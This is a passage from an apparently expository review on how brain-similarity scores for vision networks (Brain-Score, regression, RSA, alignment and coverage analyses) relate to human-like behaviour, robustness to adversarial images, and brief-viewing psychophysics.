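Brain-Score puts many such tests on one public platform and scores every model on the same set. In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) argue that vision science had studied one brain area or one task at a time, which made it hard to tell whether a new model was better overall. Each benchmark combines a dataset with a rule for comparing the model to it, and Brain-Score's *Benchmarks* documentation defines a score of 1 as a match at the noise ceiling.

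The 2019 version averaged four scores, one each for predicting V4, IT, human behaviour, and how long IT takes to resolve an object's category. By the time of a competition that ended in March 2022, there were 33 benchmarks covering V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour, according to *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022). Some of these compare how a property, such as the fineness of detail that cells prefer, is spread across a model's units and across an area's neurons, rather than testing predictions of individual neurons.

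For the main behavioural benchmark, 1,472 people saw an object for 100 milliseconds and chose which of two objects it was. The score depends on whether the images that are hard for people are also hard for the model, so a model that made no mistakes would not get full marks. Ahlert and colleagues note that the platform also has a third group, engineering benchmarks, for performance on computer vision tasks. The overall vision average combines only the neural and behavioural groups, according to *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026).

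A high Brain-Score could therefore refer to a model's predictions for IT alone or to an average that already includes human behaviour. Only the IT score could be independent evidence that resembling the brain leads to behaving like a person. The average also depends on how the tests are weighted. In 2020, Schrimpf and colleagues weighted all benchmarks equally because any other choice seemed arbitrary, and they hoped that researchers would debate the weights. They also worried that developers might tune models to the published tests, so they proposed limiting how often anyone could submit a model and continually adding new benchmarks.

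Interpreting even a single score requires knowing how it was calculated. In a worked example in Brain-Score's code repository, a raw correlation of 0.225 and a ceiling of 0.816 give a final score of 0.076. This score is the square of 0.225 / 0.816, so it is a share of variance and looks much smaller than the corresponding correlation of 0.28. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) describes the platform's ceiling for V1 and V2 as a correlation between halves of the data. If the 0.816 is this kind of reliability and its square root has not been taken, the correct share would be 0.225² / 0.816, or about 0.062.

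### Regression and representational similarity

The main alternative to regression is representational similarity analysis (RSA), the name for correlating a model's table of differences between images with a brain's. A common measure of the difference between images i and j is

d_ij = 1 − corr(x_i, x_j),

where x_i and x_j are the lists of activations, or of brain responses, for the two images. Standard RSA has no weights to fit, so it cannot adjust the model to suit the brain.

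The two methods can disagree about the same network. Suppose most of a network's units respond to colour and a few respond to shape, while a brain area responds only to shape. Regression can give the colour units weights near zero and predict the area well. RSA includes every unit without reweighting, so a red ball and a red box would look alike in the network's table and different in the brain's, which would lower the score. A good regression score shows that the network contains the brain area's information in a form that weighted sums can extract. RSA shows whether that information also dominates the network's representation, as it does the brain area's.

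Neither result establishes shared invariances. If weighted sums of a network's activations perfectly predicted a brain area's response to every possible image, any two images with identical activations would produce the same response in that area, so the network's metamers would also be metamers for the area. But the network might still respond to changes that don't affect the area, because regression can discard the units that respond to them. Real scores also fall well short of perfect prediction, and a good fit on photographs may not extend to metamers, as the disagreements among Ono and colleagues' encoding models suggest.

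### Different networks with equal scores

Very different networks can get almost the same score. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) reported this for still images in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) found the same with newer networks and video in *Only Brains Align with Brains*. They compared 47 networks with 19 areas of visual cortex, using both regression and RSA on fMRI recordings of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second clips.

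V-JEPA 2, a family of networks that learn by predicting hidden parts of videos, scored highest overall on both measures. Other top networks had learned quite different tasks. Two versions of CLIP had learned to match pictures with captions, and VGGT had learned to work out a scene's three-dimensional structure. Höfling and colleagues counted a network as equivalent to the best if its average score fell within the 95% confidence interval of the best network's average. Most areas had several such networks.

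This criterion is generous because the interval mainly reflects differences between the ten people, which affect every network. Comparing two networks within each person might separate some that now count as tied. But that would not solve another problem with the regression scores. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should resemble a brain as closely as brains resemble one another. The best networks already met or exceeded this standard in almost every area by regression, though not by RSA. A network can predict a person's responses better than another person's brain can, partly because recordings of the other brain are noisy and a network's activations are not. Averaging the other nine people's recordings reduces the noise and sets a considerably higher standard.

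Höfling and colleagues therefore added a test of how an area relates to the rest of visual cortex, which they call alignment pattern analysis. They took one person's V1, for example, and scored how well it matched each of the 19 areas in another person. If M is the score between two sets of responses, the result is a list of 19 numbers:

α(V1) = [M(V1, area 1), M(V1, area 2), …, M(V1, area 19)].

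They made the same list for the network stage that best matched V1, then correlated the two lists. The idea is that features become more complex from V1 onwards, so a good model of V1 should not match later areas just as well. A stage that matches them equally well may still be useful for predicting V1, but it does not relate to the other areas as V1 does.

The brains' patterns were consistent from person to person and differed between areas. For six areas, they also resembled the pattern of physical connections in brain scans of 1,065 other people. No network reproduced the patterns as well as another person's brain did. The networks with the highest ordinary scores for an area often had less brain-like patterns than lower-ranked ones, and V-JEPA 2 did poorly for most areas. For most areas, few candidates remained when Höfling and colleagues required a network to be among the best on both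 measures. The ordinary score is still necessary because correlating two lists ignores their overall level, so a network stage that matched every area badly, but in the right proportions, could have a perfect pattern.

### Equal scores from different parts of the response

Two networks can also get the same score by predicting different parts of a single brain area's response. For example, the voxels in an area might vary in two independent patterns, one that follows the image's brightness and one that follows its curved edges. A network that predicts only the first pattern could then have the same average accuracy as a network that predicts only the second.

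Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, separated such patterns using fMRI recordings of eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs several times. They split the repeated responses into random halves many times and predicted one half from the other. Noise differs between the halves, so the patterns that keep reappearing in these predictions are reliable parts of the area's response. The researchers weighted each pattern by how consistently it reappeared, and the first three carried 88.6% of the total weight on average.

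They then predicted the same area's responses from a network or from another person's brain. The predictions can vary only in certain patterns across the voxels. Let u be a reliable pattern, scaled to length 1, and let P be the projection onto the patterns that the predictions can form. The coverage of u is

uᵀPu = ‖Pu‖²,

which is 1 if the predictions can form the whole pattern and 0 if they can form none of it. Predictions from another person's brain covered 96% of the leading pattern and a weighted average of 87% of the first ten.

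Nakamura and colleagues tested four network designs, each in a version trained on ImageNet and an untrained version with random weights. In 29 cases, the two versions of a design predicted responses in a brain area almost equally well, with correlations within 0.01 of each other. Across these cases, the average difference between versions was 0.0024 in accuracy and 0.149 in coverage. In 23 of the 29, the difference in coverage was larger than it was for 90% of equally accurate pairs of human brains, and the trained version had the higher coverage in 21 of those 23.

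An untrained network has learned nothing about objects, so these ties show that a single accuracy figure is weak evidence of what a network has in common with a brain area. The recordings came only from V1 to V4, where random filters may do fairly well because cells respond to simple features. Such ties may be rarer in IT. Coverage measures whether the predictions can vary along a pattern, but they could do so inaccurately, so Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside accuracy.

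### Testing whether the right model wins

Nobody knows which network is most like a brain, so researchers cannot check a ranking of networks against the truth. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this kind of ranking method by generating data from a known source. They worked with human judgments rather than brain recordings, but fitted the networks in a similar way.

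Avitan and Golan fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million odd-one-out choices that people had made online among photographs of objects. For each network, the fit multiplies the final activations x by a square matrix W, which can strengthen, weaken or mix any of the units. The similarity of images a and b is then

s_ab = (x_a W) · (x_b W),

and the probability that the fitted network picks a as the odd one out of a, b and c is

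p(a) = exp(s_bc/T) / [exp(s_ab/T) + exp(s_ac/T) + exp(s_bc/T)].

The more alike b and c are, the more likely the network is to pick a. The number T controls how variable the answers are, and Avitan and Golan set it so that the synthetic answers were as variable as people's. People's choices match the majority of other participants 67.8% of the time.

Avitan and Golan then used each fitted network in turn to generate a set of synthetic answers. They refitted all 20 networks, including the source, to those answers, starting from each network's original activations, and tested them on answers about images left out of the fitting. If predictive accuracy identifies the right model, the source should predict those answers best. They ran 600 simulations for each of 18 dataset sizes, and picking a network at random would have been right 5% of the time.

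With a few thousand judgments, the source ranked first less than 20% of the time. With 100,000, which is typical of smaller experiments, it ranked first less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it did so less than 80% of the time. Adding ten more networks lowered that last figure to about 70%. The method was also often wrong on easier questions. At the largest size, it identified how the source had been trained (with labels, without labels, or on images paired with text) 73.7% of the time, and whether the source was a convolutional network or a transformer 70.3% of the time, though those were the only two options.

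The errors were systematic, with one version of CLIP repeatedly coming first on answers that other networks had produced. Recovery was no better when Avitan and Golan reduced every network to 500 dimensions, so large networks did not come first simply because they had more weights to adjust.

A better explanation is how much the first fit changed each network. If a network's original similarities are far from people's, fitting it to millions of human choices changes it heavily. The synthetic answers come from this changed version, but in the test the network starts again from its original activations and has to relearn the entire change from those answers. A rival that was close to human judgments from the start has less to learn, so it can end up predicting the answers better than the network that produced them. Avitan and Golan's analysis supports this account. Networks that the first fit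 had changed most were harder to identify, as were those whose fitted representations spread information over many dimensions.

Restricting the fit made the source easier to identify, but the networks then predicted real human choices less well. With the full matrix, several networks came close to the noise ceiling on the human data, and none was significantly better than all the others. A researcher who cared only about accuracy would choose the full matrix, even though it is the worst setting for identifying the right network.

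Avitan and Golan caution that their rates do not carry over to brain recordings, which consist of many continuous measurements rather than single choices among three options. The problem could be milder or worse there. Their test was also easier in one respect than a real comparison of networks with people or brains, because the candidates always included the true model, which is almost certainly absent in a real comparison. As one remedy, they suggest choosing images on which the networks disagree, because a flexible fit can too easily mask the networks' differences on ordinary images.

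### The case for a linear fit

Some fitting is hard to avoid when predicting the responses of individual neurons. Two monkeys' brains do not match neuron for neuron, so one monkey's IT would fail as a model of another's if the test required a one-to-one match.

Weighted sums are a reasonable choice because, to a first approximation, a neuron adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and responds according to the total. The next area could therefore use any information that a weighted sum can extract from the current one in a single step. Kubilius and colleagues built this idea into their network, CORnet-S, which has four stages named after V1, V2, V4 and IT and chooses a category from weighted sums of the last stage's output. The restriction to weighted sums also limits how much the fit itself can contribute to the score. A more powerful fit, such as a second deep network,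 could learn to recognise objects from raw pixels and would give almost any starting point a high score.

This argument justifies using a network as a stand-in for the input to a later brain area, but it gives less support to the claim that the network and the brain represent images in the same way. A regression that predicts a brain area's responses from a network can ignore half the network's units, and we then can't tell from a good score whether the brain has any counterpart to that half. Fide and colleagues addressed this by also predicting the networks' units from IT.

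Brain scores have also separated models when the differences between them were large. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* used ridge regression in 2014 to compare how well models predict IT. Maier and colleagues credit early work of this kind with showing that networks trained on visual tasks predict the ventral stream better than models designed by hand. Scores also differ among modern networks. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) found that, across 135 of them, predictions of IT got worse as accuracy on ImageNet rose. In Höfling and colleagues' comparison, 26 networks trained on indoor scenes scored consistently below all the others. A low score can therefore count against a network, even when the scores cannot show which of the leading networks is most like the brain.

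## Whether models with higher brain scores behave more like people

Brain scores would help someone choose a model for its judgments if models with higher scores also behaved more like people. Researchers usually test this by measuring many existing models' brain scores and how closely their behaviour matches people's, then checking whether the two correlate. For several years, the evidence seemed to support a link.

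### The early trend

Networks that recognised objects more accurately used to predict brain responses better too. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* cites an early correlation of 0.92 between ImageNet accuracy and predictions of IT responses, though the link was already weaker among the most accurate networks. According to Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, networks' decisions also became more like people's as accuracy rose, partly because the networks made fewer mistakes and partly because the pattern of their remaining errors became more human.

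The trend fitted a popular theory of the visual system. If IT exists mainly to recognise objects, any system that learns to do this well might develop similar representations. Improving accuracy would then also make models more brain-like and human-like. When Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score in 2018, DenseNet-169, CORnet-S and ResNet-101 scored highest, but even these left considerable variation in the neural and behavioural data unexplained.

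While models' accuracy, brain scores and similarity to human behaviour all rose together, nobody could tell whether resembling the brain contributed anything to human-like behaviour beyond what accuracy did. The question became easier to study once the three stopped rising together.

### Scaling up the networks

Existing networks differ in design, size, data and training method all at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided this by training more than 600 networks themselves, varying size and data separately. They used ImageNet and EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories chosen to reflect the objects that matter to people. Some networks were trained on the whole collection and others on as little as one image per category.

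Gokce and Schrimpf scored each network for V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour. For behaviour, they fitted a simple classifier to the network's activations on 2,160 labelled images. They then used 240 other images to find which objects the network mistook for which others, and correlated this pattern with the confusions in the behavioural data.

Behavioural alignment rose with computation along the curve

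S = 1 − 1.29 C^(−0.07),

where S is the score and C is the computation spent on training, in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations. The curve approaches a perfect score of 1, but very slowly. Halving the remaining gap takes about 20,000 times as much computation, because 2^(1/0.07) is roughly 20,000. Perfect agreement is therefore an extrapolation far beyond any network in the study.

The neural scores instead levelled off as computation grew, with the fitted curve approaching 0.43 on a scale where 1 is the best possible score. Adding training data helped more than enlarging the network. The estimated ceiling was 0.44 when only the network grew, 0.48 when the amount of ImageNet data grew, and 0.50 when the amount of EcoSet data grew. Scores for behaviour and IT improved the most with scale, and those for V1 and V2 the least.

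ResNets and EfficientNets, which are convolutional throughout, had high neural scores before any training. Vision transformers started lower and needed far more data, but all the architectures ended up with similar scores. Much of a network's neural score can therefore come from its architecture rather than from what it has learned about objects.

Among large networks, behaviour keeps becoming more like people's while the neural score barely changes, so that score does little to help identify the network that behaves most like a person. These networks may still have been becoming more brain-like in ways the test could not detect. The recordings from V1 and V2 covered only 315 texture images, and those from V4 and IT covered 2,560, which limits how well any regression can recover a relationship between thousands of units and a neuron.

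### When higher accuracy meant a worse match

In a 2023 paper, Linsley and his co-workers compared 104 networks on three sets of IT recordings from Brain-Score and found that the most accurate networks predicted the responses less well than some less accurate ones did. They then tested 135 networks on new recordings from two monkeys. Each monkey saw only 14 photographs, but the experimenters moved each photograph around so that the neurons responded to one part of it after another. This let them map which parts drove the neurons.

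The decline appeared again. ResNetv2-152x4 (84.9% accurate on ImageNet) predicted the neurons no better than a small ConvNeXt (74.3%). One possible reason, based on the maps, is that the neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects, and things that usually accompany faces, while the best-fitting units in highly accurate networks responded strongly to the background. Neither self-supervised nor adversarial training removed the problem.

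The 2025 paper extended the comparison to several hundred networks. On Brain-Score's data, networks predicted IT better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, then worse as it rose further. On the recordings with maps, EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on ImageNet, matched IT only as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, those with higher accuracy or more training data tended to predict IT better, but Linsley and colleagues found no feature of design or training that explained why some of the more accurate networks predicted it better than others.

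The size of the decline is uncertain. The trend lines follow the best-scoring networks at each level of accuracy, so they show the most that networks achieved, not the typical case. The mapped recordings also came from regions the experimenters chose for their response to faces, and 28 photographs is a very small sample. The agreement with Brain-Score's larger datasets makes a chance result less likely.

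One comparison may also have found a plateau and the other a decline because they tested different kinds of networks. Gokce and Schrimpf trained their networks on ImageNet or EcoSet with standard methods. The other comparison included networks first trained on far larger collections of internet images, sometimes with captions, which made them more accurate.

### The disagreement about behaviour

The two groups measured different things when they tested behaviour, though their results appear to contradict each other more directly here. In one study, models behave more like people as they scale, while in the other they behave less like people as their accuracy rises.

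Linsley and colleagues used an online game called ClickMe to map which parts of a photograph people consider important. Players highlight the parts that would help a network recognise the object. For each network, the researchers calculated how strongly a tiny change to each pixel would affect its decision, smoothed the result into a similar map, and correlated it with the human map. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched people best, capturing about half the variance in the human maps. The match fell sharply among more accurate networks, which relied more on backgrounds and even on watermarks.

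A network could label every photograph of a boat as people do because it had learned to recognise water. Its answers would match people's in a test of which categories get confused, but a map of the image regions it relied on would differ from theirs. Ahlert and colleagues found signs of this separation across 42 models. The similarity between model and human maps did not correlate significantly with any other measure of alignment they examined. The two kinds of map are also not quite comparable, since the human maps show what a person thinks is helpful and the network maps show sensitivity to minute changes in the image.

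The choice of images widens the difference. In the behavioural benchmark, each object appears on an unrelated background, so the background doesn't help a network identify the object, and the fitted classifier can learn to ignore it. In ImageNet photographs, the background is often a good clue. The range of networks also matters, because Gokce and Schrimpf's curve includes many that were trained on only a few images per category. These networks can become much more human-like simply by learning to recognise objects.

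Both results can therefore be correct. Linsley and colleagues accept that networks' errors have become more like people's. Someone who only wants a model's answers on ordinary photographs might not care that it relies on the water to recognize a boat. But the model's answers could stop matching people's when the boat is on a trailer, with no water in the picture.

### Decisions decoded from neurons

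Brain scores usually count everything a neuron responds to, including features unrelated to what an object is. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) compared only the part of a representation useful for a task.

To tell boats from cars, for example, the method first condenses a network's final activations to 25 dimensions, then finds the direction that best separates the two categories. An image's position along that direction is its decision variable. A typical boat lies far to one side, and a boat that looks rather like a car lies near the middle. Applying the same steps to a monkey's neurons gives a second list of positions for the same images. Qian and colleagues correlated the two lists within each category, so that the overall difference between boats and cars would not raise the result, and averaged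 over all pairs of categories.

They corrected the result for noise, as researchers do for brain scores. To do this, they split each monkey's neurons, or each network's units, into halves and calculated

ρ = r_cross / r_self,

where r_cross is the typical correlation between halves from different observers and r_self is the typical correlation between halves of the same observer.

The recordings covered 3,200 images in eight categories and 100 neurons from V4 and IT in each of two monkeys. The monkeys only looked at the images, so the decisions are those a simple readout could make from their neurons. The two monkeys correlated at 0.57. For 43 networks trained on ImageNet, the average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29, and it tended to be lower for more accurate networks (r = −0.70). For thirteen networks trained on larger datasets, it was lower still, at 0.24.

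Nine adversarially trained networks averaged 0.27, so this training did not bring them closer to the monkeys. The networks did become more like one another, averaging 0.69 despite their different designs. Adversarial training seems to push networks towards a common solution that the monkeys do not share. This is in some tension with the finding that it makes metamers more recognisable to people, but the two results measure different things. Metamers test which changes a network ignores. Even if a network stopped ignoring the changes that destroy an object for human viewers, the boats that are ambiguous to it could still differ from those that are ambiguous to a monkey's neurons.

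The figure of 0.57 is a rough standard because it is based on only two monkeys. Qian and colleagues also warn that the objects may not have mattered to the monkeys as they would to people.

### Errors on distorted images

Error consistency tests behaviour more directly, particularly on images hard enough that people make mistakes. The main source of data has been *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, a 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues in which people and networks labelled distorted images, including outlines and silhouettes. Networks agreed with one another more than people did, but they agreed very little with people. Networks trained on larger datasets came closer to people.

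Qian and colleagues reanalysed the responses to outlines and found that two features of the method had exaggerated the pattern. One was the cap that a gap in accuracy places on error consistency. For a gap of d,

κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²).

When a network's accuracy differs from people's by 40 percentage points, κ cannot exceed about 0.31. Networks trained on more data are more accurate on distorted images, so their κ could rise partly because this limit rises.

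The other was the step that turned a network's probabilities for ImageNet's 1,000 categories into a choice among 16. On outlines, this step made networks heavily favour certain answers. Networks with the same bias make many of the same mistakes, which raises their agreement with one another. When Qian and colleagues replaced this step with a classifier fitted to the networks' activations, the unusually high agreement between networks largely disappeared. On the monkey data, a similar classifier gave a κ of 0.13 between networks and monkeys, 0.23 between networks, and 0.22 between the two monkeys.

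Removing the bias makes sense for comparing representations, but less so for someone who plans to use the network. If a network gives most outlines the same few labels, its users will get those labels, even if a better classifier could extract more accurate ones from its activations.

Newer models have narrowed the gap on silhouettes. Four commercial models reached the noise ceiling in Athreya and Malladi's test, but their developers do not disclose the activations needed to calculate brain scores, so their results cannot be used to test whether brain scores predict agreement with people.

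### How an average can mislead

A single ranking of models by likeness to the brain and human behaviour depends on how it combines the two. Ahlert and colleagues showed that measures of alignment correlate weakly, and also examined the overall Brain-Score as it stood in 2024. Although this score was the plain average of a model's neural and behavioural scores, behavioural scores explained 95.25% of its variance and neural scores explained 33.33%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the two kinds of score are correlated, so some of the variance they explain overlaps.

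The imbalance arises because the part that varies most between models has the most effect on their average scores. Suppose model A has a neural score of 0.45 and a behavioural score of 0.40, while model B has 0.38 and 0.60. Even if A is among the best models on the neural tests and B is mediocre, B has the higher average, 0.49 to 0.425. Similarly, the top two models in the real ranking were 71st and 75th on neural scores.

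A rough calculation from the two percentages implies that behavioural scores varied nearly four times as much as neural ones. If models with higher neural scores tended to rank higher overall, the percentages also imply a correlation of about 0.39 between neural and behavioural scores. That would be a loose link, with each score accounting for about 15% of the variance in the other.

The ranking of models depends on how the scores are combined. When Ahlert and colleagues rescaled every measure to have the same spread before averaging, the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.92. Averaging each model's ranks on the separate measures instead gave a correlation of only 0.47. A researcher who correlates "brain-likeness" with some other property could therefore get a different answer by choosing a different average.

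Behavioural measures also don't always agree. Measures from the same set of distorted images agreed well with one another, but how well a model predicted people's odd-one-out choices was more closely related to its scores for V1 than to its scores for IT or the other behavioural tests. This is surprising if IT is where the brain represents objects, and it suggests that results for one kind of human judgment may not carry over to another.

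### Brain scores and adversarial robustness

People ignore the tiny perturbations that change a network's answer, so robustness to them is one human invariance that researchers can test without recruiting human participants. If models that are more like the brain also share more human invariances, models with higher brain scores should be more robust.

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on 118 models and later repeated the analysis with 144. They took each model's scores on 105 Brain-Score benchmarks and attacked the model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four methods for finding adversarial perturbations. The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most one step out of 255, because larger ones would have fooled nearly every model and left few differences to explain. The table gives the share of variance in robustness that each type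 of average score explained in the 144-model sample.

| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

Average neural and behavioural scores explain little of the variation in models' robustness, and they explain less as the attack gets stronger. At the largest attack budget, neither these scores nor engineering scores had a statistically significant relationship with robustness. In the earlier sample of 118 models, neural scores explained at most 13% of the variation, behavioural scores 7.1% and engineering scores 27%, so adding 26 models weakened all three relationships.

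Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better. At the largest budget, the best neural predictor was how well a model predicted V2's responses to images of natural textures. Among the engineering benchmarks, the best predictors were those that test whether a model classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict. Higher scores on fMRI benchmarks tended to go with lower robustness, so averaging all the benchmarks together loses much of the information.

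These individual links are still modest. Hoak and colleagues plotted them on a scale from about −0.4 to 0.4, which suggests that even the best benchmark accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. The links may also reflect training more than resemblance to the brain. The sample included adversarially trained models, and the robust models formed a tight cluster with similar scores across the benchmarks. If adversarial training makes models robust and also changes how they process texture, robustness and texture processing will correlate even if human-like texture processing contributes nothing to robustness.

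The comparison also left out seven models that were among the most relevant to it, because AutoAttack could not run on them properly. These models, like VOneAlexNet, have a first stage built to imitate V1, which disrupts the gradients the attack needs. Hoak and colleagues suspect that earlier tests overestimated the robustness of such models for the same reason.

### Texture and the meaning of a brain score

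A network might predict human brain responses well but recognise objects differently from people, if the two share something simpler than object recognition. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) proposes that they share texture, meaning local patterns without the overall arrangement that makes up an object's form. According to the paper, researchers have widely taken accurate predictions of neural responses as evidence that networks and brains recognise objects by shared computations, even though networks that recognise objects better do not reliably predict the responses better.

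Researchers could test this proposal by scrambling a photograph so that it keeps its textures but loses its overall shape. If brain scores depend mostly on texture, a network's activations for the scrambled version should predict the brain's response to the original photograph about as well as its activations for the original do. A high brain score would then be weak evidence that the network uses overall shape as people do, and the weak link between brain scores and behaviour would be less surprising.

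*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* tested whether networks with higher brain scores perceive textures as people do. It used 12 convolutional networks and 5,640 photographs of textures that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as "striped", "woven" and "blotchy". For each network, the study recorded which features tended to occur together in an image, grouped the images by that measure alone, and calculated how much the groups revealed about the human classes. The best network's groups carried about 2.7 bits of information about the human classes, out of about 5.5 for a perfect match.

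The quality of the groups did not correlate significantly with any part of Brain-Score. The correlations ranged from −0.03 for behaviour to −0.26 for V2, but with only 12 networks, these estimates are very imprecise. For IT, the correlation was −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.64 to 0.50, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate positive correlation.

This does not refute the idea that shared texture processing explains networks' brain scores. All 12 networks may have the relevant features to a similar degree, which would leave no differences to correlate. Words such as "woven" may also depend on more than local patterns. The type of network seems to matter too. De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) found in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* that three vision transformers were better than a convolutional network at predicting how well people recognise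 textures.

### Why a correlation across models cannot settle the cause

Brain scores and human-like behaviour do not diverge in every comparison. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* reports that models making more use of dimensions that recur across networks had higher brain scores and behaved more like people. Differences in design, training data, size and accuracy did not explain why some models had more of these dimensions. The dimensions tend to concern what an image depicts, so a model that has them could do well on both tests without one result causing the other.

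Results from moving images also give some support for a link. Kar (2026), in *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, compared people, macaque IT and a range of networks on videos in which an object's appearance changed but its motion stayed the same. People and IT were robust to this change, unlike most networks trained to recognise videos. Networks trained to predict what happens next were also robust, and they matched IT most closely. Yet no network reproduced the shift in IT's responses from appearance early on to motion later. Learning to predict could have produced both the robustness and the match to IT, in which case raising the match another way might not improve robustness.

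Comparisons across existing models also treat each model as independent evidence, although many are closely related. Qian and colleagues found that networks from the same family had much more similar decision variables than networks from different families. Twenty versions of ResNet therefore provide much less evidence than twenty unrelated networks would, and a correlation across models may only reflect differences between families.

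The choice of models can even reverse the result. In a sample that runs from barely trained networks to good ones, IT scores will rise with accuracy, but in one that starts at 70% accuracy on ImageNet, they may fall as accuracy rises. If the scores are nearly equal, as they were for human IT among the architectures compared in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, they cannot explain differences in behaviour. Models that tie on prediction can still differ under a harder test. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models differed in how well they could design images to drive monkeys' neurons to precise levels.

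A brain score based on monkey data is limited evidence of how closely a model behaves like people. Monkeys can learn to sort pictures into animate and inanimate things and apply the rule to new pictures, but they fail with categories defined by culture. Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, describes their behaviour as closer to that of networks trained on images alone than to that of people. A network could match a monkey's visual cortex perfectly and still lack what it needs to agree with people about culturally defined categories.

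Changing one thing about a network and measuring the effects gives better evidence about cause. The 2023 paper reports an experiment of this kind using the neural harmonizer, a method that penalizes a network during training when its map of important pixels differs from the map people made in ClickMe. Six networks trained this way predicted the monkeys' IT neurons significantly better than the best of the other networks, without the usual loss of accuracy. So the decline in how well accurate networks predict these neurons is avoidable, and it is at least partly due to the features the networks learn.

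The harmonizer can raise a network's brain score by making the network use more human-like evidence. The hope behind brain scores is the reverse, that making a network more like the brain will make it judge more like a person. Testing this requires training networks on brain recordings and checking whether their answers become more human.

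## Whether images that fool models also mislead people who see them briefly

Adversarial perturbations let researchers test directly whether a change that alters a model's answer also alters a person's, which comparing scores across existing models cannot show. A researcher computes a change to a photograph that moves a network's answer from "cat" to "dog", shows people the changed photograph, and checks whether their answers also shift towards "dog". If they do, the usual description of these perturbations as changes people ignore is not quite right.

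Almost everyone who looks at a perturbed image of a cat for a few seconds still says "cat", so an experiment with ordinary viewing times would show very little. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore showed each image for less than a tenth of a second.

### Why experimenters limit viewing time

One reason is that brief viewing makes people err often enough for a small effect to be detectable. Suppose a person's impression of a photograph is a number, positive for "cat" and negative for "dog", that varies randomly from one viewing to the next with a standard deviation of 1. With a long look at a cat, the average impression might be 4, and a perturbation that lowers it to 3.7 would cause less than one extra error in 10,000 trials. With a brief look, the average might be only 1, and the same perturbation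 would lower it to 0.7 and raise the error rate from 16% to 24%.

The other reason is that the visual cortex has many recurrent connections, which carry signals back to earlier areas or sideways within an area and may correct a mistaken first impression. The networks that Elsayed and colleagues attacked have no such connections and pass information only forwards. Experimenters try to interrupt the brain's recurrent processing with a mask, a strong pattern that replaces the image as soon as it disappears. If the mask works as intended, people have to rely on something closer to a single forward pass.

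Brain recordings support part of this reasoning. Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, showed people pictures of objects, each followed by a mask after a gap of 17 or 600 milliseconds. In a two-choice task, people were right about 79% of the time with the early mask and 88% with the late one. A classifier could identify the object from electrical activity on the scalp about equally well in both conditions for roughly the first 110 milliseconds, but then did worse with the early mask. *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking* describes a similar pattern in recordings from V1, where masks suppress activity after about 100 milliseconds and mostly spare the earlier response.

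Researchers still disagree about why masks have this effect. According to *Beyond core object recognition*, some think the mask's signal travels by a faster forward route and disrupts the image's signal, while others attribute the effect to inhibition between neighbouring circuits or to interrupted feedback. A simulation in *A computational investigation of feedforward and feedback processing in metacontrast backward masking* (Silverstein, 2015) suggests that inhibition and interrupted feedback may both contribute.

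The early response may not be a single forward pass either. In *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026) recorded from V4 and IT while two macaques looked at 1,000 photographs. V4 activity at 46 milliseconds predicted IT activity at 74 milliseconds, and V4 activity at about 80 milliseconds predicted IT activity at about 120. The earlier transfer carried mostly simple features, and the later one carried more information about categories. A mask that appears 63 milliseconds after an image should reach V4 about 63 milliseconds after the image does. The two bursts of V4 activity are only 34 milliseconds apart, so if human timing is similar, both could happen before the mask interferes. Brief viewing therefore probably reduces recurrent processing without eliminating it.

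The effect of a mask also depends on the image. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, masking made people significantly less accurate on the eight hardest kinds of altered image but not on the nine easiest. *The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In its model of how people judge orientation, a mask at about 50 milliseconds does the most harm when a person's first impression differs from the one they would settle on without the mask. A perturbed image of a cat could be such a case, if it looks like a dog at first and later processing corrects the mistake.

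### The 2018 experiment

Elsayed and colleagues used ImageNet photographs in three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. For each photograph, they computed a perturbation that moved ten convolutional networks towards the other category in the pair. A perturbation that fools several networks often fools others that played no part in making it, so they hoped that it would also affect people. They combined the networks' probabilities into a geometric mean,

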